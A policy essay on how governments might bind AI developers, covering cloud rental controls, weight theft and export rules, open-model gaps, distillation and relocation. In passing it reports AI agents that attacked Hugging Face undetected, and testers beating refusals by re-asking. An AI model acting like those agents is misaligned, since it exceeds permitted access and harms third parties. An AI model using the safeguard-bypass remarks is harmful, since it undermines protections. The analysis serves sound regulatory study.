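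Shell customers are an older and probably greater problem. A Chinese developer could pay a Thai software firm to rent 3,000 H100s in its own name. Because the firm's headquarters and owners would be in Thailand, an ownership check would find nothing wrong. A careful provider might ask why a firm with 20 employees and no AI product is spending $66 million a year on chips. Huawei obtained millions of dies from TSMC through companies that nobody questioned closely enough. A rental is easier to disguise than a chip design because the provider never sees what the customer is making.

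The rule also covers providers without American owners, because it applies to the chips. A Malaysian provider with Nvidia hardware needs new Nvidia hardware every few years. A provider that used only Chinese chips would have no such supply to lose, but few such providers could offer much computing power. Replacing the reported Aolani arrangement alone would take about 9 percent of the AI computing power that Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, and Chinese companies want those chips at home. If Huawei's output grows as quickly as the more optimistic forecasts suggest, the rule will become less effective by around 2030.

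A safety regulator is worse off when a Chinese developer switches to domestic chips than when it keeps renting abroad. While the developer rents in Johor, the provider can see how much computing it uses and tell roughly when it begins a large training run. Once the developer trains on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, or on H200s it has bought legally, only Chinese authorities can see this. Under an export ban, regulators give up this information to slow China down. A reporting duty would have kept the customer and the information, but it would also have let Chinese developers train larger models.

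### Could the same contracts carry safety duties?

A government could require cloud providers to accept large AI customers only on certain conditions. This would be much more useful for some duties than for others, because a provider sees the amount and type of computing but not the model itself.

| Safety duty on the developer | What its cloud provider could do |
|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Measure the computing and report it separately |
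| Test a model before release | Ask for a regulator's certificate, but not confirm that the tests were good |
| Report serious incidents | Pass on signs of trouble, such as attack traffic from the customer's servers |
| Be able to shut a model down | Switch off the servers it rents out |

Cloud contracts would be most useful for enforcing reporting rules. If a developer told California that it had trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just below SB 53's threshold, and its cloud provider's records showed 2 × 10²⁶, the regulator would know what to investigate. The developer could hide the difference only with the provider's help. A developer that split a run between two providers would still appear in both sets of records. A shutdown order would also be easier to enforce if the weights were only on rented servers. Shutting down a model with copies at three providers would take orders to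 all three, and copies on the developer's own machines would keep running.

Cloud contracts cover only part of frontier AI training. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on other companies' clouds, but Google trains on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all frontier training takes place on rented chips and that a reporting rule misses 10 percent of the training on those chips. The rule would then cover 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent, of frontier training. Extending it to companies that use their own chips would bring in the other half, but the regulator would have to verify those companies' figures by other means, such as power bills and inspections.

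Customers can also change providers much faster than a company can move a data center. A developer whose contract is ending might choose a provider in a country without the duty, paying only to copy its data and adapt its software. Heim and colleagues say this is why their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. The November rule shows that one government can partly avoid the need for agreement by making access to new chips conditional on the provider's conduct. If American chip sellers could supply only providers that reported large training runs, a developer would find few providers that didn't report. Reporting would cost so little that few providers would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid it.

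Such a condition would face the same export-law limit as a safety duty enforced through fabs. Neither the November rule nor the Remote Access Security Act would apply to an American developer renting chips from an American provider in Virginia, an arrangement used to train some of the most advanced models. Congress would have to create that duty separately, and none of the three main federal proposals places its safety duties on cloud providers.

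## Can the weights of a trained model be kept in one place?

When a rental in Johor ends, the chips stay, but the weights trained on them can leave. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. The table shows how long copying them would take.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 2.8 terabytes |
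|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second (a home connection) | 2.6 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 6.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 37 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | Under 4 minutes |

Copying weights also leaves the developer with all of them, so a count can't reveal the theft. Nvidia discovered that 50,000 chips were unaccounted for at Megaspeed by counting the ones that remained. When weights are copied, the developer's service runs as before, and the only trace may be unusual outgoing traffic. If the police seize the thief's drive, they still can't know how many other copies exist.

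The first leaked copy of a model's weights does nearly all the damage, because whoever has it can make more. Smuggled chips add to China's supply one at a time, so a regulator who stops half of them halves the problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the ease of copying as a reason to control weights very strictly, because after a single diversion it would be difficult to stop them from spreading around the world.

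Two early leaks happened after developers had given copies of their models to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not bring them back under its control. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had shared for early testing.

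### Security before release

Until a developer shares a model's weights, how easily they can move depends on how well the developer guards them. At this stage the weights are held by a few companies with known addresses, much as leading-edge chipmaking is. The companies have a strong reason to protect them, since a thief could sell the same product without paying for the training. But a developer doesn't bear most of the harm a stolen model might do to others, so it will probably spend less on security than a regulator would like.

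A developer with customers in many countries keeps copies of the weights in many data centers, which makes them harder to guard. If each site has an independent 1 percent chance of theft each year, the annual chance of at least one theft is about 3 percent with three sites and 26 percent with 30.

In 2024 the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security, the highest of which must withstand the most capable states. It urged companies to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included limits on how much data could flow out of the systems holding the weights.

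Such limits make a large file harder to steal. Suppose a server produces 10,000 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each. If the developer caps outgoing data at that rate, a thief who controlled the server would need more than two years to extract 2.8 terabytes. The limit works less well if the thief controls hundreds of servers, and it does not stop an employee who can carry out a drive.

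Outsiders can't easily judge how good these defenses are now because companies keep the details secret. California's complaint gives some reason for doubt. It alleges that OpenAI missed its agents' attack on Hugging Face for the full two and a half days it lasted, which is almost long enough to copy Kimi K3 over a home connection. A company that misses its own agents' traffic for days might also miss a slow theft of weights. However, the complaint doesn't allege that anyone took weights, and a developer may watch its weights much more closely than its experiments.

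### The American export classification for weights

In January 2025 the US government tried to control weights directly. BIS added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to its list of controlled goods and technology for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Anyone sending such weights abroad would need a license, and BIS would presume against granting one except for the United States and 18 friendly countries or territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could also store weights in most other countries without a license if they met security conditions.

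The rule applied to some foreign models too, because BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to weights trained on chips made with American technology. A French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in France would have needed an American license to send the weights to a company in Brazil.

Several things fell outside the control:

- Weights that a developer had published.
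- Closed models less capable than the best published one.
- Published models that someone had trained further, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the original amount, whichever was higher.
- Use of a closed model over the internet, where the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Because published weights were exempt, a developer needed a license to give its weights to one company in Brazil but not to publish them for the whole world. BIS argued that published models were useful to small companies and safety researchers and weaker than the best closed ones, and that none was then known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

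Because thieves wouldn't apply for a license, the rule could reduce theft only by keeping weights out of poorly guarded foreign sites. It set no security standard for weights stored in the United States. Its security conditions would be the easiest part for a safety regulator to borrow, because they let a developer continue as long as it took precautions.

The rule was never really tested. It was part of the AI export rules that BIS declined to enforce in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The November 2026 regulation that restricted remote access also removed ECCN 4E091, Morrison Foerster notes.

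The Commerce Department seems to have tried restricting who can use a model. On 22 June 2026, a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's Commerce Development Promotion Center (2026) reported that the department had barred foreigners from using two AI models. The center's 6 July bulletin reported that the department had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's core models. If these were the same order, it lasted only a few weeks. A ban on use is easier to enforce than a ban on copies, because the developer can refuse foreign accounts as long as the weights stay on its own servers.

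### China's draft controls

China took a similar approach on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

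The two governments differ on new releases. Under the American rule, a developer could publish any weights. China's draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, so Beijing would still have a say before a model becomes public. The draft would also prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

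Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, while the final rules are pending. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 22 October, six days after the proposal, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Registration therefore doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle.

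The Chinese government could make the release of model weights a point of enforcement. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Because the strongest open models are Chinese, the Chinese government has more power than any other over what the rest of the world can download. The government also says it wants to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software without human help. But its main aims are national security and competition with the United States, so it won't always block the models that a foreign safety regulator would want blocked.

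### How far behind are the open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

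The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Earlier releases show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June.

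| Who measured | What they measured | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner to expert level. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

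The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make their models look better than they are. A three-month gap on a general index therefore probably understates the gap in dangerous abilities. All of these figures compare open models with publicly available closed models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

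### What the gap does to a rule for closed developers

Suppose a law requires closed developers to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and attackers switch to an open model as soon as one is good enough. If open models are six months behind, the law stops those attackers for six months, or 25 percent of the two years after an ability first appears. If the gap is three months, it stops them for 12.5 percent of that period.

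The safeguards on open models do little to slow attackers. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, though it may have been harder to trick than other Chinese open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. Anyone with the weights can also train refusals away, even if the developer trained them well.

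ECCN 4E091 in effect allowed for this problem by exempting closed models weaker than the best model with published weights. If the rule had still been in force in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have set that threshold, and the rule would have covered little beyond closed models released in the previous three months.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in dismissing limits on Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, because even a few months can help defenders a lot. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. If software makers can use the strongest closed models first, they have some months to find and repair such flaws.

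The gap also matters less for some safety duties than for others. A leak undermines duties to monitor users or shut the model down, but it doesn't undo the testing a developer did or the safety framework it published before anyone else had a copy. If the danger comes from a new model that a company is using internally, open models a few months behind don't weaken the rule.

A rule that slightly raises the price of closed models is unlikely to push many customers to open ones. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Customers who still choose a closed model at about 45 times the price probably won't switch because a testing requirement adds a few percent.

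### The moment of release

Publishing weights is irreversible, so the best time for a regulator to act is just beforehand, when the developer is still a single company that authorities can find and controls every copy. Developers already leave a short interval before publication. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

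A law could make such an interval compulsory and give the regulator access during it. In the summer of 2026, AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only once its weights were public, when a bad result could change only how defenders prepared. The tests would have to be harsher than those for a closed model because users can remove the safeguards. The regulator needs to know what the model does without them and what it could do after some extra training.

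If only the United States imposed this duty, it would cover Amazon, whose model is six months behind, but not Moonshot, whose model is three months behind, because Moonshot is outside US jurisdiction. A user who wanted the more capable model could still download it from China.

### Hosting platforms and memory

Many people use open models without downloading them, by paying a hosting company to run them. Others get the files from a platform such as Hugging Face. Both kinds of company have known addresses and could remove a model on a regulator's order. AISI used third-party hosts to run the open models it tested, so these hosts already provide a good part of the access.

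Ordering a platform to remove a model would stop casual users and might reduce everyday harms such as fraud, but it would do much less against a determined group. The platform can't delete files from its users' computers, so each day between publication and the order makes the order less effective. Someone abroad can also post the files again, and users could turn to ModelScope, a Chinese platform run by Alibaba.

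Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each takes at least 35 of them, which means five eight-chip servers. Those servers would cost over a million dollars, but a group could rent them for $100 an hour at the $2.50 per chip per hour assumed earlier. Forty H100s are about 5 percent of what a foreign data center may rent to Chinese customers without a license, so a threshold designed to catch frontier training would miss a rental this small. Cloud checks on such small customers would also cover a huge number of ordinary businesses.

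Memory requirements limit the scale of misuse more than they limit access. Five servers can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a group running thousands of attacks in parallel would need more chips and be easier to notice. This constraint weakens as smaller models catch up with larger ones.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weights never leave the original developer's servers, so encrypting or guarding them will not prevent distillation.

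The answers are cheap and small. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, which Willison says is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A million 2,000-token answers from Opus would therefore cost about $40,000 and take up roughly eight gigabytes, 1/350 the size of Kimi K3's weights.

The rival still needs chips, skilled staff and a decent model to start from, and its copy will usually be weaker than the original, at least outside the areas the questions covered. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the progress in open models comes from distillation. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on user feedback may also give closed developers an advantage that is harder to copy.

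Neither ECCN 4E091 nor China's draft would prevent distillation, because neither restricts online access to models. A stricter rule would have to limit who can use a model and how much, which would affect millions of honest customers. Providers can look for accounts that send vast numbers of unrelated questions around the clock, but a rival can spread its questions over thousands of accounts or buy access through resellers. Unlike a chip seller, a provider has a commercial reason to search thoroughly, because customers who distill its model are using its answers to build a competitor.

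## Do AI companies move to escape rules?

AI safety laws impose duties on companies, so if developers could move cheaply, the laws would bind only those that chose to stay. AI companies have warned several times that strict rules would drive business away, but their best-known warnings have not come true.

### Warnings and what followed

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the EU's draft AI Act might overregulate companies like his, and suggested that OpenAI could stop operating in Europe. DW (2023) reported that two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

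SB 1047 was a California bill meant to stop people from using AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or to develop biological weapons, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. In August 2024, when the legislature was about to vote, OpenAI wrote a letter opposing the bill and warning that it would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI did not say that it would leave the state, but Fortune (2024) summarized the letter as a claim that companies would. Wiener, the bill's author, replied that leaving would not help them because the bill covered any developer doing business in California. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so nobody could test the prediction.

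A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a "last ditch" measure if the state blocked its plan to become a for-profit business. OpenAI denied planning to leave, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). The dispute with the state threatened a $19 billion funding deal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. By comparison, the maximum fine under SB 53, the safety law California passed the same month, is $1 million per violation. In October 2025, the state's attorney general allowed the restructuring and said OpenAI had committed to staying in California.

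### Conduct since the state laws passed

No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters because of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI was still based in San Francisco when California sued it in November 2026, 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53. Five of the six companies that signed the White House safety accord are based in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The sixth, SpaceX, did leave California for Texas, but not over AI. Elon Musk announced the move in July 2024, before SpaceX acquired his AI company, and blamed a state law on what schools tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. A month later he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill. An owner can therefore move a headquarters for political reasons, even when the rule he objects to costs the company almost nothing.

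Anthropic announced new offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, three months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI have also hired researchers in London and Zurich, which are outside the EU. This is weak evidence of avoidance, because the Act applies to models offered in the EU, wherever the researchers work.

Moving costs a developer far more than complying. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees in San Francisco and a fifth of them refuse to move to Texas. If replacing each one costs $500,000 in recruitment and lost work, the move costs $400 million. Complying with a law like SB 53 might take 50 people at $500,000 each per year, or $25 million a year. Even if moving freed the developer from the law, it would take 16 years to recover the cost of the move. SB 53 applies regardless of where a developer has its headquarters, so moving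 would probably save nothing.

These laws have not been a severe test of whether AI companies will move to escape rules. SB 53's duties are light, and the RAISE Act is not yet in force. A binding testing requirement or a limit on how fast models improve would burden companies far more. A list of departures would also miss any new company that chose to start outside California.

### What European manufacturers told interviewers

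Economists have measured how seriously to take such warnings from manufacturers. For *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014), Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner used telephone interviews with managers at 761 firms in six European countries. The interviewers asked open questions about how future carbon prices would affect the firm's location, then scored the answers from 1 (no effect) to 5 (the firm would close or leave entirely). A score of 3 meant that at least a tenth of production or jobs would go abroad. The managers did not know about the scoring.

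Most firms expected no effect on where they produced, and the average score was well below 3. The low scores are more convincing because managers had a reason to exaggerate, since the EU was giving free emissions permits to industries that seemed likely to leave. But the interviews took place in 2009 and concerned carbon prices after 2012, so managers were reporting what they expected to happen, not whether their firms had moved.

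The researchers then calculated that the EU could cut the total risk of job losses by more than half, without giving away any more permits, if it gave each free permit where it did most to keep jobs from leaving. A companion paper found that firms with high carbon costs were more likely to leave, but that firms in industries with a lot of foreign trade were not. The EU had nevertheless exempted many industries because of their foreign trade.

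AI developers resemble the second group, since they sell worldwide but a testing duty would cost them only a small share of their revenue. A legislature that weakens a rule for everyone because a few companies might leave repeats the mistake the EU made with its permits. If two of ten developers would leave, weakening the rule for all ten gives up the safety benefit at the eight that would have stayed and complied.

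### Manus moves to Singapore

The startup behind Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, did change countries. Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. That June it moved its headquarters to Singapore, laid off much of its Chinese staff and stopped serving customers in China, according to Yang (2026), writing for DoNews. The American company Meta bought it in December for $2 billion.

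China's foreign investment security review office prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in April 2026 and ordered the companies to undo it. State television said the ban was aimed at companies that shed their Chinese origins to go abroad, a practice analysts call "Singapore-washing". China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) reports that Manus had moved without Chinese approval.

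Meta complied, even though it is American and Manus was by then a Singapore company. On 11 August Manus announced that it was leaving Meta and would delete data that some users had created since the purchase (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By September its founders were running it independently again (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). Tencent, HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and ZhenFund, which had invested in Manus before the sale, agreed to buy Meta's stake for about what Meta had paid. Tencent was due to become the largest shareholder.

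The reversal probably cost Meta a lot. ifeng (2026) reports that Manus's annual revenue grew from $100 million at the time of the purchase to $400–500 million by June 2026. Meta paid 20 times revenue, and at that multiple Manus would have been worth $8–10 billion. That estimate is too high if the growth depended on Meta, whose advertising system had helped Manus find customers.

China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, but the company's move to Singapore largely survived. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By July, the plan was for it to remain a Singapore company with Tencent as a minority shareholder, according to TMTPost (2026). A Chinese safety rule for AI services offered in China still wouldn't cover Manus, because it no longer offers its services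 there.

Manus had commercial reasons to leave China and was not escaping a safety duty. Its product ran on Western language models, and the leading American developers don't sell access to theirs in China. But the case shows how a government can keep power over a company that has left. Meta and the earlier investors all had reasons to care about Beijing's goodwill, and the Chinese investors do most of their business in China. A small country without that kind of influence over investors would have found it much harder to reverse the sale.

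### Moving a company on paper

American companies have moved their legal residence abroad while leaving their American factories, staff and customers where they were. In these moves, called corporate inversions, a company puts a new foreign parent at the top of the group, often by merging with a smaller foreign company. The United States could still tax the group's American profits, but it lost most of its claim to profits earned elsewhere. The new parent could also lend money to the American business, whose interest payments then reduced its taxable profit.

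Congress tried to stop this in 2004 by looking at who owned the new parent. If the old company's shareholders held at least 80 percent of it, and the group did little real business in the new country, the United States would keep taxing the parent as an American company. Between 60 and 80 percent, the group lost only some tax benefits. Companies responded by choosing larger merger partners. When the medical device maker Medtronic merged with Covidien, an Irish company, in 2015, its old shareholders received about 70 percent of the new Irish parent. Medtronic kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota.

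The Treasury then tightened the rules several times. In April 2016 the drugmaker Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Allergan, another Irish-registered company, two days after the latest change. Inversions became rare after Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent in 2017, which removed much of the reason for them.

An AI developer could do the same, keeping its researchers in San Francisco under an Irish parent company. A safety duty on companies headquartered in the United States might then no longer apply, even though the danger would be the same. A duty on anyone who trains or sells a model in the United States would still cover the developer.

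### The weakness of headquarters tests

Governments use several tests to decide which country a company belongs to, and a company can change the result of each without changing its work.

| Test | What decides the result | How a company can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The country whose law created the company | Merge with a foreign company or set up a new one |
| Management | Where the top executives work | Move a small number of people |
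| Ownership share | Whether a restricted company owns at least half | Sell shares until the stake falls below half |
| Ultimate parent | Where the company at the top of the chain is based | Put an owner with no visible ties at the top |

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) used analysis by C4ADS, the nonprofit that also traced smuggled chips, to identify two American companies with Chinese owners among Nvidia's customers. One of them, RiCloud AI in San Jose, belongs to a Shenzhen company called Yuxing InfoTech and has preferred partner status with Nvidia. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* that RiCloud recently agreed to lease $120 million of Nvidia-powered servers to a Taiwanese whiskey company. The deal is worth almost 200 times the whiskey company's profit last year, which was $609,000.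 US authorities have not accused RiCloud or its parent of breaking any rules, according to Kommersant (2026).

The other company, Aivres, is a server maker formerly called Inspur Systems. Its Chinese parent, Inspur, was added to the US Entity List in March 2023, and the American business appeared under its new name that August. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia, Asia Times reports, citing the *New York Times*. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the buyers included Megaspeed and Aolani.

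In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed one, but it suspended the rule two months later under a trade truce with China. That November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Inspur held only 33 percent of Aivres. Deutscher calls Aivres an Inspur subsidiary, and some Chinese commentators say a different state-owned company now fully controls it. If the *Journal* is right, the rule wouldn't have covered Aivres even if BIS had enforced it. In any case, Nvidia's sales to Aivres within California weren't exports. Under the November 2026 licensing rule, Aivres's own shipments to Malaysia now generally need a license, whoever owns the company.

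A Chinese-owned company that passes for an American one evades export controls, but a safety-testing duty for American companies would still cover it. An American developer would escape that duty by passing for a foreign one.

### What happens when governments compete for AI companies

A company can gain from being able to leave a market even if it never does. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model the choices of governments and companies as a game in *AI regulation* (2025), an article in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and if they evade, the government either steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies can withdraw from the market. The game ends in no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal, depending on what each step costs each side.

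In this game, a developer can gain by threatening to leave even if it never would. In an invented example, complying costs a developer $30 million and leaving costs $400 million. Evasion costs $10 million if the government tolerates it and $80 million if the government steps up enforcement. A government that is willing to enforce its rule gets compliance, because $30 million is less than $80 million, and one that isn't gets evasion. The developer stays in either case. But if it convinces officials that leaving would cost only $20 million, they will expect the rule to drive it away and may decide not to regulate, which would save the developer $30 million.

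Governments also compete for investment and for influence over technology. Lancieri and colleagues argued that this forces a choice between two problems. If each government goes its own way, companies can exploit the differences or have to build separate products for different countries. If governments agree on common rules, companies may get those rules written for their own benefit. Groups of countries with similar interests may cooperate, but Lancieri and colleagues thought that neither a worldwide system nor a world that simply copied EU rules was likely in the near future. They expected governments to guard their independence most closely over computing infrastructure and training data.

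The fragmentation they predicted has largely happened, with the EU, China and the United States each regulating AI differently. Their expectation that American policy would favor industry has held up less well. They pointed to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from the bill. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. In 2026 the lawmakers behind those laws asked leading AI companies to agree on an independently verified limit to the pace of development, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Such a pact would cover its members wherever they were based, but a company that refused to sign could go faster.

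Under EU privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads cases against it, so companies can choose their regulator by choosing an office. Many American technology companies chose Ireland. Lancieri and colleagues say that the industry captured the Irish regulator and blocked enforcement, but that is too strong, since Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. For general-purpose AI models, the EU gave enforcement to the European Commission, so a developer can't change its regulator by moving its European office from Paris to Dublin.

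## Does access to users give regulators a hold on foreign developers?

A developer that moves its head office from Paris to Singapore still has customers in Paris, and few of them would emigrate because their government made chatbot companies test their models. A rule for everyone who serves people in France therefore still applies after the move, as a destination tax would.

A government can easily write a rule for foreign developers that serve local users. To enforce it against a company with no local office, the government must be able to threaten something the company values, such as its local revenue, or get help from businesses that do have local offices, such as app stores and payment firms. Users must also appear online to be in the country where they are. A person in Paris can use a virtual private network (VPN) to route their connection through a computer in another country, so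 the website's operator sees a visitor from that country.

### The Brussels effect

Some companies follow EU rules even in countries where no law obliges them to. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect. She set out five conditions for it:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The government has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
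- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something inelastic, such as consumers, and not to something mobile, such as capital, for the same reason as in tax theory.
- Companies find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere than to make separate versions.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to the AI Act, which was then only a proposal. They noted that Europeans stay in Europe but may buy less of a product if a rule makes it more expensive or worse, and that companies are more willing to leave a shrinking market. They tentatively expected companies to adopt parts of the EU's rules worldwide. This was most likely for large American firms selling systems that the proposal called high-risk, which made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. Among these systems, it was likely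 for medical devices but less likely for credit scoring, because credit scoring markets tend to be regional.

Separate versions of a model cost the most when a company has to change something basic early in development and then maintain both versions. Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, so a rule about training would probably change the model that users everywhere get. A filter that blocks certain requests is much easier to vary because a company can switch it on in one country and off in another.

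Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to regulate AI more strictly than the EU. That still holds for federal law in December 2026, although the SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast models gain capabilities would go further than anything in the EU's AI Act.

### When a developer stays in a market

A developer that cares only about money keeps serving a country as long as

π > c + v

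Here π is the developer's yearly profit in the country before the rule, c is the cost of complying, and v is the cost of making and running a separate version for that country. If the developer would lose less by selling the compliant version everywhere, it does so, and v is instead the profit it loses elsewhere.

Suppose complying with either of two rules costs $60 million a year. One rule requires safety tests, which don't change the model, so v is zero. The other bans a popular feature. Dropping the feature worldwide would cost the developer $200 million in profit, so it would rather pay $90 million for a separate version.

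| Yearly profit in the country | Safety tests (total cost $60 million) | Feature ban (total cost $150 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $800 million | Stays and sells the tested model everywhere | Stays with a separate version |
| $100 million | Stays and sells the tested model everywhere | Leaves |
| $40 million | Leaves | Leaves |

The largest market can impose both rules, but only the tests benefit people in other countries. The smallest market can't impose either rule on its own, but it could accept the test reports that the developer already writes for a larger market. If that cut the cost of complying to $2 million, the developer would stay. Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to copy EU rules partly because a company that already complies in Europe faces little extra burden when another country requires the same thing.

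The risk of fines adds to the cost of staying in a market. For a developer with $20 billion in worldwide revenue and $500 million in EU profit, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide revenue would be $600 million, more than a year's EU profit. If the developer expected such a fine once every ten years despite its best efforts to comply, that would add $60 million a year to its costs, as much as the testing rule itself costs. A vague rule with heavy fines may therefore drive away companies that would have obeyed a clear one.

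### What the EU can demand of a foreign developer

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Act also covers AI systems from outside the EU when organizations in the EU use their output, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

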